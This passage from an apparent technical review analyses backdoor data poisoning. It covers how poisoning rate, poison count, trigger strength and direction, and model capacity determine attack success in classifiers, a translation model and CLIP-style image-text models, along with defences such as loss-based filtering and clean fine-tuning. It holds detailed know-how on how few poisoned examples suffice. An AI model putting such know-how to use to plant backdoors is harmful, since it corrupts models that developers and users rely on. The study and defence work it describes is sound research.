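For an illustration with invented numbers, let the patch appear in every triggered image and in one of every 99 clean ones, so that R is about 99. Suppose also that clean images with the patch never have the target label. An ideal classifier chooses the likeliest label, so it switches to the target as soon as the probability above exceeds one half. That happens when ρR is greater than 1 − ρ, or

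ρ > 1 / (1 + R),

which is 1% for R = 99. An ideal generator trained on the same mixture does not choose the likeliest output. It draws a sample, so the target appears in a share of its outputs equal to the probability itself.

| Poisoning rate | Ideal classifier gives the target | Ideal generator gives the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | never | 33% of the time |
| 1% | tie | 50% of the time |
| 2% | always | 67% of the time |
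| 5% | always | 84% of the time |

The generator starts responding to the trigger at a lower poisoning rate than the classifier does, but saturates at a much higher one. It would need a poisoning rate of about 16% to produce the target 95% of the time. If the target is a single picture, the average MSE also falls gradually, along with the share of outputs that miss the target. The difference comes from sampling, not from the type of output, so a language model that always picks the most probable token would switch abruptly, as the classifier does.

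In real classifiers, ASR rises gradually with the poisoning rate, perhaps partly because R differs between inputs. If R is 99 for half of the triggered test images and 999 for the other half, the ideal classifier's ASR jumps to 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and to 100% at 1%. With thousands of different values of R, the many small steps approximate a smooth curve.

Only the share of poisoned examples matters in this illustration, because adding clean data also adds clean images that happen to contain the patch, and these count as evidence against the target. But if the trigger never occurs in clean data, R is infinite, and both ideal models give the target every time at any poisoning rate above zero. The remaining obstacle is that a real model has to learn the connection between trigger and target from a limited number of examples.

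### Trigger size and direction

Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 adds this overlap between clean and triggered inputs to the core inequality. In simplified notation,

E*_bd ≤ E / ρ + C (H / ρ)^α

E*_cl ≤ E / (1 − ρ) + C (H / (1 − ρ))^α.

The left-hand sides now measure error against what the attacker wants, which is the target on triggered inputs and the answer of an ideal unpoisoned model on clean ones. The overlap term H is based on the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. This probability is calculated for each class, and H is the larger value. The constants C and α depend on how the loss measures error, and α is 1 for squared error. A low poisoning rate magnifies the overlap as well as the model's ordinary error.

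The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, within each class, clean inputs become rarer in every direction away from the average. Second, the loss changes smoothly with the model's estimate. Third, a trigger that points from one class average towards the other must be long compared with the distance between them, though a trigger at right angles to the line joining the averages can have any length.

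Theorem 2 gives lower limits on error. If the trigger moves inputs to a region where clean inputs are common, some error is unavoidable however much data the learner has. The poisoning rate ρ barely affects the lower limit for triggered inputs, where it appears only as the factor (1 − ρ)^β. With squared error, β is 2, so the factor is 0.998 at a rate of 0.1% and 0.90 at 5%. Neither theorem therefore proves that an attack must fail when the rate is low. In their 2023 preprint, Wang and colleagues wrote that a small ρ "will" lead to poor performance on triggered data. They changed this to "can" in the published version, which is all that an upper limit on error supports.

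Theorems 3 and 4 cover the case where the number of training examples, n, grows while the poisoning rate stays fixed. Both assume that the error on the poisoned mixture falls as fast as a clean model's error on clean data. Theorem 3 also assumes that the inputs in each class follow a multivariate normal distribution, with the same spread in both classes. The best trigger of a given length then points in the direction in which clean inputs vary least, because few clean inputs lie far along it. The trigger's squared length must also grow with n, and be at least on the order of ln n.

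This requirement follows from the definition of success, under which the poisoned model's errors must shrink as fast as an unpoisoned model's error. More data makes that standard stricter, so the overlap has to shrink. Because a normal distribution has thin tails, a slightly longer trigger reduces the overlap enough. Going from 10,000 training examples to a million raises ln n by half, so the trigger has to be only about 22% longer.

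Theorem 4 covers data that do not vary in some direction, such as images in which one pixel is always black. A trigger in that direction does not overlap with clean data, and it succeeds at any length above zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains attacks whose triggers people cannot see. It is also consistent with the success of Gu and colleagues' single-pixel trigger, since the corner of a digit image is normally black.

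The theorem describes the limit of unlimited data, and results on finite training sets match it less closely. At a poisoning rate of 5%, Wang and colleagues varied the brightness of a patch in the corner of MNIST digits. A brightness of 1 out of 255 gave an ASR of 72%, 3 gave 91% and 30 gave 99%. The corner is almost always black, so by Theorem 4 even the faintest patch should work once there is enough data. On CIFAR-10, where corners vary, the ASR rose from 51% to 99% over the same range. The faintest patch also reduced clean accuracy to 82% on both datasets. Conflicting labels on nearly identical training inputs would explain this drop.

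To test the effect of the trigger's direction, Wang and colleagues simulated two normally distributed classes with 100 training points and a poisoning rate of 20%. The triggered error was lowest when the trigger pointed along the axis with the smaller variance, as Theorem 3 implies, and longer triggers reduced it further. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) confirm the result about direction with a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes at a poisoning rate of 5%. However, when they kept the test trigger fixed and strengthened only the training trigger, the ASR rose to a peak and then fell. A very strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model fits them without giving the trigger's direction much weight, so a weaker trigger at test time has little effect. Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and testing,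 so this finding does not contradict their result about trigger length.

### When the number of poisoned examples matters

The upper limit in Theorem 1 also has a consequence for the question of share or number, although Wang and colleagues do not draw it. Suppose that the overlap is negligible, which leaves E / ρ. If the overall error falls in proportion to 1/n, so that E = c/n for some constant c, then

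E / ρ = c / (ρn).

The product ρn is the number of poisoned examples. Adding clean data lowers the poisoning rate, but it also lowers the overall error by the same factor, so the limit on triggered error depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

If the error falls more slowly, as c/n^γ with γ below 1, the limit becomes c n^(1−γ) / (ρn). To keep the limit constant, the attacker has to raise the number of poisoned examples, ρn, in proportion to n^(1−γ). The table starts from 500 poisoned examples among 50,000, a rate of 1%, and shows how many are needed to keep the same limit when the training set grows to 5 million.

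| Overall error falls as | Poison count needed | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 500 | 0.01% |
| 1/√n | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| 1/n^0.00065 | about 49,850 | just under 1% |

In the last row, the attacker has to keep the share almost constant. The exponent comes from a standard result that Wang and colleagues cite for general-purpose methods such as nearest neighbours. The error of these methods often falls as n^(−2/(p+2)) when the ideal probability changes gradually across inputs. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, p is 3,072. Neural networks learn much faster than that because they exploit regularities in images, so the row is an extreme case. However, how fast a model learns its task affects whether adding clean data protects it.

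The argument has three gaps. Keeping an upper limit constant is enough to preserve the guarantee, but the attack might work with less poison. The constant c would also have to stay the same as the rate falls, which Wang and colleagues do not prove. Finally, the overlap is never exactly zero unless the clean data leave the trigger's direction unused. For squared error, the overlap contributes H/ρ, ignoring the constant C. With an overlap of one in a million and 500 poisoned examples, that is 0.01% in a training set of 50,000 and 1% in a set of 5 million. In a set of 500 million it reaches 100%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

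Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attack can succeed when ρ shrinks towards zero as the data grow. They write that the necessary condition on ρ "remains unclear" and conjecture that it depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm. They give the example of k-nearest neighbours, which assigns an input the majority label of the k most similar training examples. If triggered inputs lie far from all clean ones and k is 11, six poisoned examples are enough for a majority, however many clean examples there are. But practitioners often raise k as the dataset grows. If k is about the square root of n, a training set of a million needs roughly 500 poisoned examples, and one of 100 million needs roughly 5,000.

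*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough for one kind of learner. The proof assumes that the learner fits every training example exactly, that the labels have no noise, and that the clean data leave at least one feature unused, which the trigger then uses. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how flexible the model is, how much error on triggered inputs the attacker will tolerate, and the acceptable risk of failure, but not on the size of the clean dataset. Because the learner makes no mistakes on the poisoned examples, their number alone determines how well it generalises to new triggered inputs.

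That fixed number of poisoned examples can be very large. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images and a triggered error of 5%, if we ignore the formula's unspecified constant, it gives a number on the order of 60,000, which is more than the whole training set. The experiments with 50 or fewer poisoned images show how much such guarantees can overestimate the number needed.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, address the open question by proving that a single poisoned example can be enough for a backdoor attack to succeed. They point out that 1/ρ equals n when there is only one poisoned example, which makes Wang and colleagues' limit useless in practice. They also object to the definition of success, because errors "of the same order" may differ by a very large constant.

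In Peinemann and colleagues' attack on a linear classifier, the poisoned example lies in a random direction and is long enough to outweigh all the clean examples together. Each clean example pulls the classifier slightly along that direction, so the required length grows roughly in proportion to n. If the clean data have no component in that direction, the required length doesn't depend on n. An attacker can therefore use a larger trigger instead of more poisoned examples. In tests on datasets including MNIST and CIFAR-10, poisoned examples much shorter than the theory requires gave an ASR of 100%. The study did not examine whether a defender would notice such an example.

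*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives a generalization bound for neural networks that depends on both the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned examples. One term is the training loss divided by the poisoning rate within the target class. Another shrinks with the square root of that rate multiplied by the training set size, and so with the square root of the number of poisoned examples if class proportions stay fixed. In a clean-label attack, no triggered image from another class carries the target label, so a model could fit the training data perfectly without learning the backdoor. The bound therefore holds only for triggers that already mislead a cleanly trained network, look similar on every image and work as a shortcut that a network can learn by itself.

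If attack success depended only on the number of poisoned examples, that would be consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that backdooring a language model during pretraining takes a near-constant number of poisoned documents. But in the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the amount of clean data also mattered. Adding clean data to 500 poisoned examples eventually weakened the effect, as the average number of poisoned examples per training batch fell below one.

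### The extension to generators

Theorem 5 extends the argument to models that produce an output for a given input, such as an image for a class label or a translation for a sentence. The attacker adds a trigger to the input and pairs it with an output drawn from a target distribution. The error now measures the difference between the model's output distribution and the ideal one. If clean inputs do not vary in some direction, any trigger in that direction succeeds, as in Theorem 4. The proof uses the same factors, 1/ρ for triggered inputs and 1/(1 − ρ) for clean ones.

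The theorem covers only the case without overlap, and Wang and colleagues prove no counterpart of Theorem 3 for generators. It holds the poisoning rate fixed and keeps the assumption that the poisoned mixture is about as easy to learn as the clean data. A distribution over images is much harder to learn than the probability of a label, so the overall error may fall much more slowly with n. If it does, the argument above implies that the attacker would need more poison as the dataset grows. The theorem also does not apply to a trigger in a diffusion model's starting noise, the method of Chou and colleagues, because that noise varies in every direction.

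Wang and colleagues tested the theorem on a small diffusion model that generates MNIST digits from a class label. They added an eleventh label, "10", and paired it with images of sevens that had a square patch in the corner. The model learned to generate patched sevens for the new label, with an MSE below 0.01 between the generated images and their targets. This is an easy case because the new label never occurs in clean data, so no clean examples conflict with the target and the model only has to learn one more class. MSE is also a poor measure for a varied set of sevens. Wang and colleagues don't report the poisoning rate or any attempt to vary it.

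The published version adds a translation experiment, and its abstract now explicitly extends the theory to diffusion models and large language models. The trigger was the word "Brunson" in the source sentence, and the target was a fixed word in the translation. The target word appeared in more than 96% of the triggered translations, while the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, fell by only 0.3%. As in the earlier experiment, the trigger has almost no overlap with clean inputs, since "Brunson" is a rare surname. There is again only one result, with no poisoning rate given. Both experiments show that a generator can learn a backdoor from poisoned data. Testing the predicted effect of ρ would require models trained at different poisoning rates, preferably with a trigger that also occurs in some clean inputs.

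## How capacity, regularisation and training determine how little poison is enough

The same poisoned data can produce very different attack success rates (ASRs) in two networks. In *Backdoor learning curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two pretrained networks for ten epochs (passes through the data) on photographs from ten classes, with 5% of the photographs poisoned. The ASR was 42% for ResNet-18 and 72% for the larger ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues' bounds take a model's overall error as given, so they don't explain why one model learns a backdoor more readily than another. Other researchers have looked for an explanation in the model's capacity and in how its training progresses.

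### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà and colleagues introduce the poison gradually. Their model minimises

L(clean data) + β L(poisoned data) + λ Ω(w),

where L is the loss and w stands for the model's weights. Ω(w) is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Such a penalty is a form of regularisation, the general name for restrictions that keep a model simple. At β = 0 the model ignores the poisoned examples, and at β = 1 they count as much as clean ones. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs against β. It resembles a rate curve, because 100 poisoned examples at β = 0.5 pull on the weights about as hard as 50 at full weight.

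The slope at β = 0 measures how readily a clean model starts to learn the backdoor. Cinà and colleagues rescale it to lie between −1 and 1:

θ = −(2/π) arctan(dL/dβ at β = 0).

A value near zero means that the triggered loss does not fall at all, and a value near 1 means that it plunges. For simple models they can calculate the derivative without retraining:

dL/dβ = −(gradient of triggered test loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of poisoned training loss).

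The last factor is the push the poisoned examples give the weights. H, the curvature of the training objective, measures how strongly the clean data and the penalty resist that push. The first factor converts the resulting weight shift into a change in the triggered loss.

The formula also bears on the question of share or number, although Cinà and colleagues do not use it that way. Take a single weight that responds to the trigger patch, and ignore its interactions with other weights. If m poisoned examples each push it with force g, and n clean examples each add curvature h, the weight initially shifts at a rate of about

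m g / (n h + λ).

When clean images vary at the patch's position, n h soon outgrows λ, and the shift depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. If clean images are always blank there, h is zero and the shift is m g / λ, which depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on the number of clean ones, provided λ stays fixed as the dataset grows. If the developer averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it, the penalty has more effect in a larger dataset, and the shift again depends on the share of examples that are poisoned.

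Most of the experiments use linear classifiers and support vector machines (SVMs) with curved boundaries, on two-class tasks with 1,500 training images. The loss on triggered images fell faster with a weaker penalty on large weights, a higher poisoning rate (1%, 10% or 20%), a larger or more visible trigger, and a more flexible boundary. The loss on clean images barely changed in sufficiently flexible models. In linear classifiers the weights grew as β rose, so a strong penalty directly hinders learning the backdoor. A flexible SVM with a weak penalty could learn the backdoor without becoming more complex.

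At a poisoning rate of 10%, Cinà and colleagues found a range of settings in which a model classified clean images accurately but mostly ignored the trigger. These settings combined a strong penalty with, for SVMs with curved boundaries, a smooth boundary. Larger or more visible triggers shrank the range. The researchers advise developers to regularise as strongly as they can while keeping accuracy acceptable. But two-class tasks favour this advice, and the researchers had chosen the pairs of handwritten digits that their models separated best. A harder task may need the flexibility that strong regularisation removes.

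For deep networks, the derivative is unstable, so they estimated the slope from the change in loss between β = 0 and β = 0.01.

| Network | Epochs | ASR, 5% poison | ASR, 15% poison | Slope, 5% | Slope, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6% | 88.0% | 0.9955 | 0.9955 |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6% | 88.9% | 0.9986 | 0.9987 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0% | 94.4% | 0.9965 | 0.9966 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7% | 95.1% | 0.9992 | 0.9992 |

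At a rate of 5%, the larger network raised the ASR by about 30 percentage points and longer training raised it by about 10. At 15%, the gains were about 6 points and 1 point respectively. Capacity and training time therefore matter most on the steep part of the rate curve. The slope is of little use here because, for ResNet-18 after ten epochs, it was the same at both rates although the ASR more than doubled. Ranking by slope also puts ResNet-18 after 50 epochs above ResNet-50 after ten, which is the wrong order.

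These rates are higher than those in most dirty-label sweeps, probably because the attack is harder. It changes the label of each triggered input to the next class, so the network has to recognise both the trigger and the original class.

### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum ask when a backdoor is possible. They define a model type's memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of inputs that it can label arbitrarily while still classifying clean data perfectly. The sets must lie where clean inputs have zero probability of appearing. An attack exists if a trigger can move inputs into such a set, and a capacity of k allows k different backdoors at once. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success.

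If a linear classifier has 100 input features but clean data span only 60 dimensions, its capacity is at least 40, because it can put any weight on the 40 unused directions without changing its predictions on clean data. If clean data fill every direction and the boundary has to pass through the origin, the capacity is zero, because any change to the boundary misclassifies some clean inputs.

A flexible model can have spare capacity even when clean data occur everywhere. In one example, inputs are points on a line and the correct label changes s times along it, while the model can change its answer up to d times. Two spare changes let the model give a wrong answer at one isolated point, which a random clean input has zero probability of hitting. The capacity is therefore at least (d − s)/2, rounded down.

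The argument explains why the ASR can climb while clean accuracy stays flat, but it does not predict the shape of the climb or help compare small networks with large ones. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success rises with the model's flexibility, whereas Cinà and colleagues found that flexible models learned the backdoor more readily. The two results are compatible because the guarantee has to cover the worst model that fits the training data, and ordinary training rarely produces that model.

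The two studies agree that regularisation can conflict with learning a backdoor. Manoj and Blum prove that a linear classifier with a strict limit on its weights cannot fit all the training data if the trigger is small compared with the gap between the classes and the attacker adds enough poison. Some training loss remains, which could alert the developer. Cinà and colleagues' linear classifiers had to increase their weights to learn the backdoor.

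### A race between trigger and features

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyse the training of a two-layer network. In their simplified data, one patch of each image contains one of K features that reveal the class, such as a wing or an ear, and the other patches contain noise. The attacker overwrites a noise patch with the trigger and changes the label. Of the n training images, about n/K contain any given feature and m contain the trigger.

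When poison is a small share of the data, the network needs roughly this many training steps to learn each pattern, leaving out constants:

trigger: n / (m σ ‖v‖³)

feature: K / (σ ‖u‖³),

where σ is the size of the random starting weights, and ‖v‖ and ‖u‖ are the strengths of the trigger and the feature. The strengths appear cubed because a stronger pattern gets a larger response at the start, and each step then changes the response in proportion to the strength squared. With a different activation function the exponent would differ. The network learns the trigger first if

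(m/n) × K × (‖v‖/‖u‖)³

is well above 1. With 100 features and a trigger as strong as a feature, the two tie at a poisoning rate of 1%. Doubling the trigger's strength lowers the tie to 0.125%. With 1,000 features it falls to 0.1%, since each feature then appears in fewer images and takes longer to learn.

Li and Liu prove that the network reaches high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate under a slightly stricter condition, with the strength ratio squared instead of cubed. The proof assumes that the trigger does not overlap with any feature and that the images have far more dimensions than there are training examples.

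The formula contains the share m/n, but the number of steps usually depends on n as well. A developer who trains for a fixed number of epochs with a fixed batch size takes twice as many steps when the dataset doubles. The two effects cancel, so only the number of poisoned images remains in the formula. Li and Liu analyse training without batches and do not make this argument, but their experiments can be used to check it. They trained small networks on two classes of MNIST digits (80 epochs) and two classes of CIFAR-10 (100 epochs), varying the dataset size and the poisoning rate independently. The table gives the lowest rate at which a patch reached an ASR above 95%, with the corresponding number of poisoned images.

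| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | not reached at 10% | 4% (80 images) |
| 4,000 | 4% (160) | 3% (120) |
| 6,000 | 3% (180) | 3% (180) |
| 8,000 | 2% (160) | 2% (160) |
| 10,000 | 2% (200) | 1% (100) |

Li and Liu conclude that a larger training set needs less poison. This holds for the poisoning rate, but the number of poisoned images required stays between 80 and 200 with no clear trend. With that number fixed, adding clean data had opposite effects on the two datasets. On MNIST, 200 poisoned images gave an ASR of 69% in a training set of 2,000 and about 99% in sets of 4,000 or 10,000. Clean data helped the attack, perhaps because the larger sets also brought more training steps. On CIFAR-10, clean data diluted the poison, and the ASR from 80 poisoned images fell from 98.9% in a set of 2,000 to 93.7% in 4,000 and 83.7% in 8,000. The measurements are noisy. With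 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ASR dropped from 98.9% to 94.0% when the rate rose from 4% to 5%.

In the experiments, a weaker trigger required more poison, as predicted, but the increase was smaller than the formula predicts. On 6,000 MNIST images, fading the patch to half its brightness raised the required rate from 3% or 4%, depending on the run, to 7%. The cube in the formula would suggest an eightfold increase. Li and Liu did not vary the number of features.

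Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give an exact analysis of a single quadratic neuron. They find that when poison is scarce, a model that learns its own features can be backdoored with a much weaker trigger than a linear analysis suggests. Security checks based on linear approximations can therefore underestimate the danger. This is a reason for caution about the resistant settings that Cinà and colleagues found, since their simple models learned no features of their own.

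### How early networks learn the trigger

If a model learns the trigger before the clean task, the loss on poisoned examples should fall before the loss on clean ones. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) observed this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* for nine attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. For six of them, the poisoned loss was almost zero after two epochs. With a patch as the trigger, it fell faster at 10% than at 5%, and faster at 5% than at 1%. In Li and Liu's experiments with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ASR settled above 95% after 24 epochs at a poisoning rate of 1%, after nine at 2% and after one at 9%.

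Li, Koren and colleagues built a defence that uses the low training loss of poisoned examples. For the first 20 epochs, their method pushes an example's loss back up whenever it drops below 0.5. The loss on poisoned examples keeps dropping below this threshold anyway, so the method can set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. Later it trains the network to get these examples wrong, which breaks the link between trigger and target. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly.

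Without the floor, low loss did not reliably identify poisoned examples. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, only 26% of the lowest-loss examples carried the trigger, compared with 10% of the whole dataset, because the network had also learned many of the easy clean images by then. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) also finds that some clean examples end training with a loss as low as poisoned ones, though most low-loss examples are poisoned. *BackdoorBench* (2024) confirms that networks usually learn poisoned examples faster, especially at higher poisoning rates, but reports exceptions for patch attacks. In those cases, the poisoned training loss was no lower than the clean loss, even though the ASR on test images exceeded clean accuracy.

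An older defence, which Manoj and Blum describe, makes the opposite assumption, that clean data is easier to fit, and so keeps the examples with the lowest loss. Li, Koren and colleagues object that the supporting evidence came only from simple patch attacks. Li and Liu's formula suggests how both assumptions could hold. A network should learn a strong trigger at a rate of 10% before most other features, but should learn the trigger later if it is weak or the rate is low. Evidence from attacks at 10% is therefore a poor guide to how early a network would learn a few dozen poisoned images in a large dataset.

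### Regularisation and clean fine-tuning in deep networks

Truong and colleagues tested four regularisers on ResNet-50 with the flower photographs, using a black square as the trigger and poisoning about 2% of the training set. They trained 50 models for each regulariser. The soft nearest neighbours loss, which depends on how images of the same and different classes cluster inside the network, was the most effective. It cut the average ASR from 82% to 51%, but the results varied widely between runs. The effect was smaller for contrastive loss, which pulls images of one class together and pushes classes apart, and for logit squeezing, which discourages large output scores. Manifold Mixup, which trains on blends of two images' internal features, did not help. Clean accuracy fell slightly with the first three regularisers and not at all with Mixup.

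These results support the general idea that a constraint on the model can hurt the backdoor more than the main task. They do not test Cinà and colleagues' account directly, because none of the four methods penalises the weights themselves. A model with an ASR of 51% is also far from resistant to the attack.

Further training on clean data worked much better. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned networks on a clean set about a quarter as large as the poisoned one. This lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 from a range of 6% to 90% to a range of 2% to 9% across all networks and triggers. On the flower dataset, the highest remaining ASR was 18%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The method was less reliable against highly visible triggers that covered the whole image.

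Li, Koren and colleagues got a very different result with a patch attack on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. They used their method to remove the most suspicious 20% of the training set, then fine-tuned the backdoored network on the rest. The ASR stayed at 99.1%. Training a new network from scratch on the same remaining data reduced it to 11.2%, so the backdoor in the fine-tuned network was mostly left over from its original training.

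This persistence fits the capacity argument. If some weights respond only to the trigger, fine-tuning on clean images should barely change them. Fine-tuning did remove the backdoor in Truong and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that their networks stored it in weights that the main task also used. However, the two studies used different poisoning rates, networks and training settings, and neither isolates the cause of the different results.

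### Trigger strength and the scale of the evidence

Cinà and colleagues' curves and Li and Liu's theory both imply that a stronger trigger needs less poison. Flynn and colleagues found that strengthening only the training trigger can backfire, which is compatible because the other two studies strengthen the trigger in both training and testing. A prediction of how little poison is enough therefore has to specify the trigger's strength at both stages.

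The evidence on dataset size covers a narrow range. Cinà and colleagues' clearest results concern simple models and 1,500 images. Li and Liu varied the size of the training set only up to 10,000 images, and their theory covers a two-layer network with two classes. Manoj and Blum's theorems also cover two classes, and their numerical test used handwritten digits. Li, Koren and colleagues worked with up to 50,000 images but did not vary the amount of clean data separately from the amount of poison. Even if the number of poisoned examples needed stays near 100 or 200 as the training set grows fivefold, it could still rise when the set grows a thousandfold.

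## Image-text models trained with a fixed number of poisoned examples

Developers train image-text models on millions of captioned pictures from the web, far more than the 10,000 images in Li and Liu's largest training set. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while increasing the training set for such models sixtyfold. The attack worked about equally well at every size with 300 poisoned examples, but with 75 it weakened once the training set passed a million image-caption pairs.

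### How the models match pictures and captions

A contrastive image-text model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and compares every image with every caption. If s_jk is the similarity between the embeddings of image j and caption k, image j contributes the loss

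−log [ exp(s_jj / τ) / Σₖ exp(s_jk / τ) ],

where τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The loss falls as the image moves closer to its own caption and away from the other N − 1, and a second term does the same for each caption. To use the finished model as a classifier, a developer writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and assigns each image to the class whose caption has the most similar embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training images.

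To plant a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis pasted a small checkerboard patch onto training images and replaced their captions with captions about the target. This resembles a dirty-label attack, except that the model can reduce its loss on a poisoned pair either by moving the image towards the caption, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption towards the image. They used many different captions for the target to make moving the patched images the easier solution.

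### The same poison in more clean data

The main test used 32 models for each of three poisoning rates, all trained on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of three million image-text pairs. At a rate of 0.01%, or 300 images, the attack success rate in zero-shot classification was 50%. The patch covered less than 1% of the image, and clean accuracy did not fall significantly.

Those runs took nearly 10,000 hours of GPU time. For the remaining experiments, Carlini and Terzis trained eight models per setting and replaced the attack success rate with a less noisy measure called the backdoor z-score. This is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average similarity of two patched images and that of two ordinary images. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, two patched images had a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary ones, a difference of five standard deviations.

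The score is a reasonable substitute for ASR because images with similar embeddings usually end up in the same class. But it measures only whether patched images cluster together, not whether they are near the target's caption. In the main test, the ASR was only 50% at a score of about five, so a steady score does not guarantee a steady ASR.

The table shows the results for the two fixed poison counts, with the poisoning rate calculated for each size.

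| Poison count | Training pairs | Poisoning rate | Backdoor z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50,000 | 0.6% | high |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | about the same |
| 75 | 50,000 | 0.15% | high |
| 75 | 1 million | 0.0075% | still high |
| 75 | 2 million | 0.00375% | lower |
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | lower, about 2.5 |

In the series with 300 poisoned examples, the poisoning rate fell by a factor of 60 and the score barely changed. If success rose steadily with the rate, the attack should have been far stronger in the smallest set. The result is consistent with success depending on the number of poisoned examples, ρn. It also matches the limit derived from Wang and colleagues' theorem for fast-learning models, which depends only on ρn.

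However, the results would look the same if success depended only on the rate and leveled off somewhere between 0.004% and 0.0075%. The series with 300 examples never goes below 0.01%, so it would be flat, and the series with 75 would fall where it did. Four poisoned images would then be enough in a set of 50,000, which seems unlikely, but Carlini and Terzis did not test it. A run with 300 examples in 12 million pairs, a rate of 0.0025%, would also help distinguish the two explanations. If only the rate mattered, the score should drop to about 2.5.

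Dilution might matter for 75 examples because of the training schedule. Every run lasted 30 epochs with batches of 1,024 pairs, so the model saw each poisoned pair 30 times whatever the size of the dataset. A larger dataset added more clean training between those exposures. In a set of three million pairs, about one batch in ten contains a poisoned pair if there are 300 of them, and about one in 39 if there are 75. With the longer gap, clean batches may weaken the link more before the next poisoned pair reinforces it.

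### What moves the threshold

In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) repeated both kinds of test on Conceptual Captions and measured the ASR itself. With 1,500 poisoned images, the ASR was 99.7% for a training set of 500,000 pairs, 98.9% for 1.5 million and 99.9% for three million. This confirms that dilution has little effect when there are many poisoned images. But with three million pairs, 75 poisoned images gave an ASR of 95.3% and 300 gave 98.1%, whereas Carlini and Terzis found 50% with 300.

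Two differences in the experiments could explain the gap. Bansal and colleagues trained for 64 epochs instead of 30, so their models saw each poisoned pair more than twice as often. They also gave the poisoned images captions of the form "a photo of a banana", as in zero-shot classification, whereas Carlini and Terzis took captions about the target from the dataset. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, used such template captions with 30 epochs of training and reached an ASR of 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or about 230 of 2.3 million images. This suggests that the captions mattered more than the number of epochs, although the optimiser and learning rate also differed from those of Carlini and Terzis.

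The number of examples needed also depends on the trigger. Huang and colleagues searched coarsely for the lowest rate at which each trigger worked well. For the five triggers that covered or distorted the whole image, they chose 0.1%, ten times the rate for the patch, but four of the five still reached an ASR of only 67% to 84% with a ResNet-50. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, a 2-by-2-pixel patch failed with 75 poisoned images, a 4-by-4 patch began to work, and patches larger than 16 by 16 brought no clear gain.

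The effect of adding more poisoned images depends on where the patch is placed. Carlini and Terzis trained 80 models at five poisoning rates from 0.0025% to 0.05%, comparing a patch that was always in the upper left corner with one in a random position. With 75 poisoned images, the fixed patch gave a z-score of 2.5 and the random patch a score near zero, because a model must be trained on a pattern in many positions before it can recognise it in any of them. Above about 300 images, the random patch did better. Adding more poisoned images barely helped the fixed patch but made the random one much more effective, and the random patch also worked wherever it appeared in the test image.

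Larger models were easier to backdoor, as Cinà and colleagues also found for classifiers. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor. With five million, the z-score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Averaging runs like those at five million parameters can obscure the fact that the attack succeeded completely in some and failed completely in others.

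The choice of target can matter more than the number or rate of poisoned examples. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) reports a test of Carlini and Terzis's attack with 500 poisoned pairs among 500,000, a rate of 0.1%. The ASR was 94% for street signs and 96% for ski masks, but practically zero for two dog breeds and a parrot. A modified attack with the same number of poisoned pairs raised the ASR for those three targets to between 57% and 89%.

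### Holding the rate fixed instead

A complementary test keeps the rate fixed and enlarges the dataset, so the number of poisoned examples grows. If only the rate matters, success should stay the same. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) ran this test on image classifiers in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, before Carlini and Terzis published their work. They poisoned 1% of the images in subsets of CIFAR-10 that ranged from 500 images to the full 50,000. The clean-label attack in the table is Turner and colleagues' attack, which uses distorted images with a patch. The hidden-trigger attack uses poisoned images that show no patch but resemble patched ones in the network's internal features.

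| Poison count | Training images | ASR, clean-label | ASR, hidden-trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 6% | 26% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10% | 50% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 4% | 56% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 30% | 59% |
| 400 | 40,000 | 68% | 62% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 92% | 53% |

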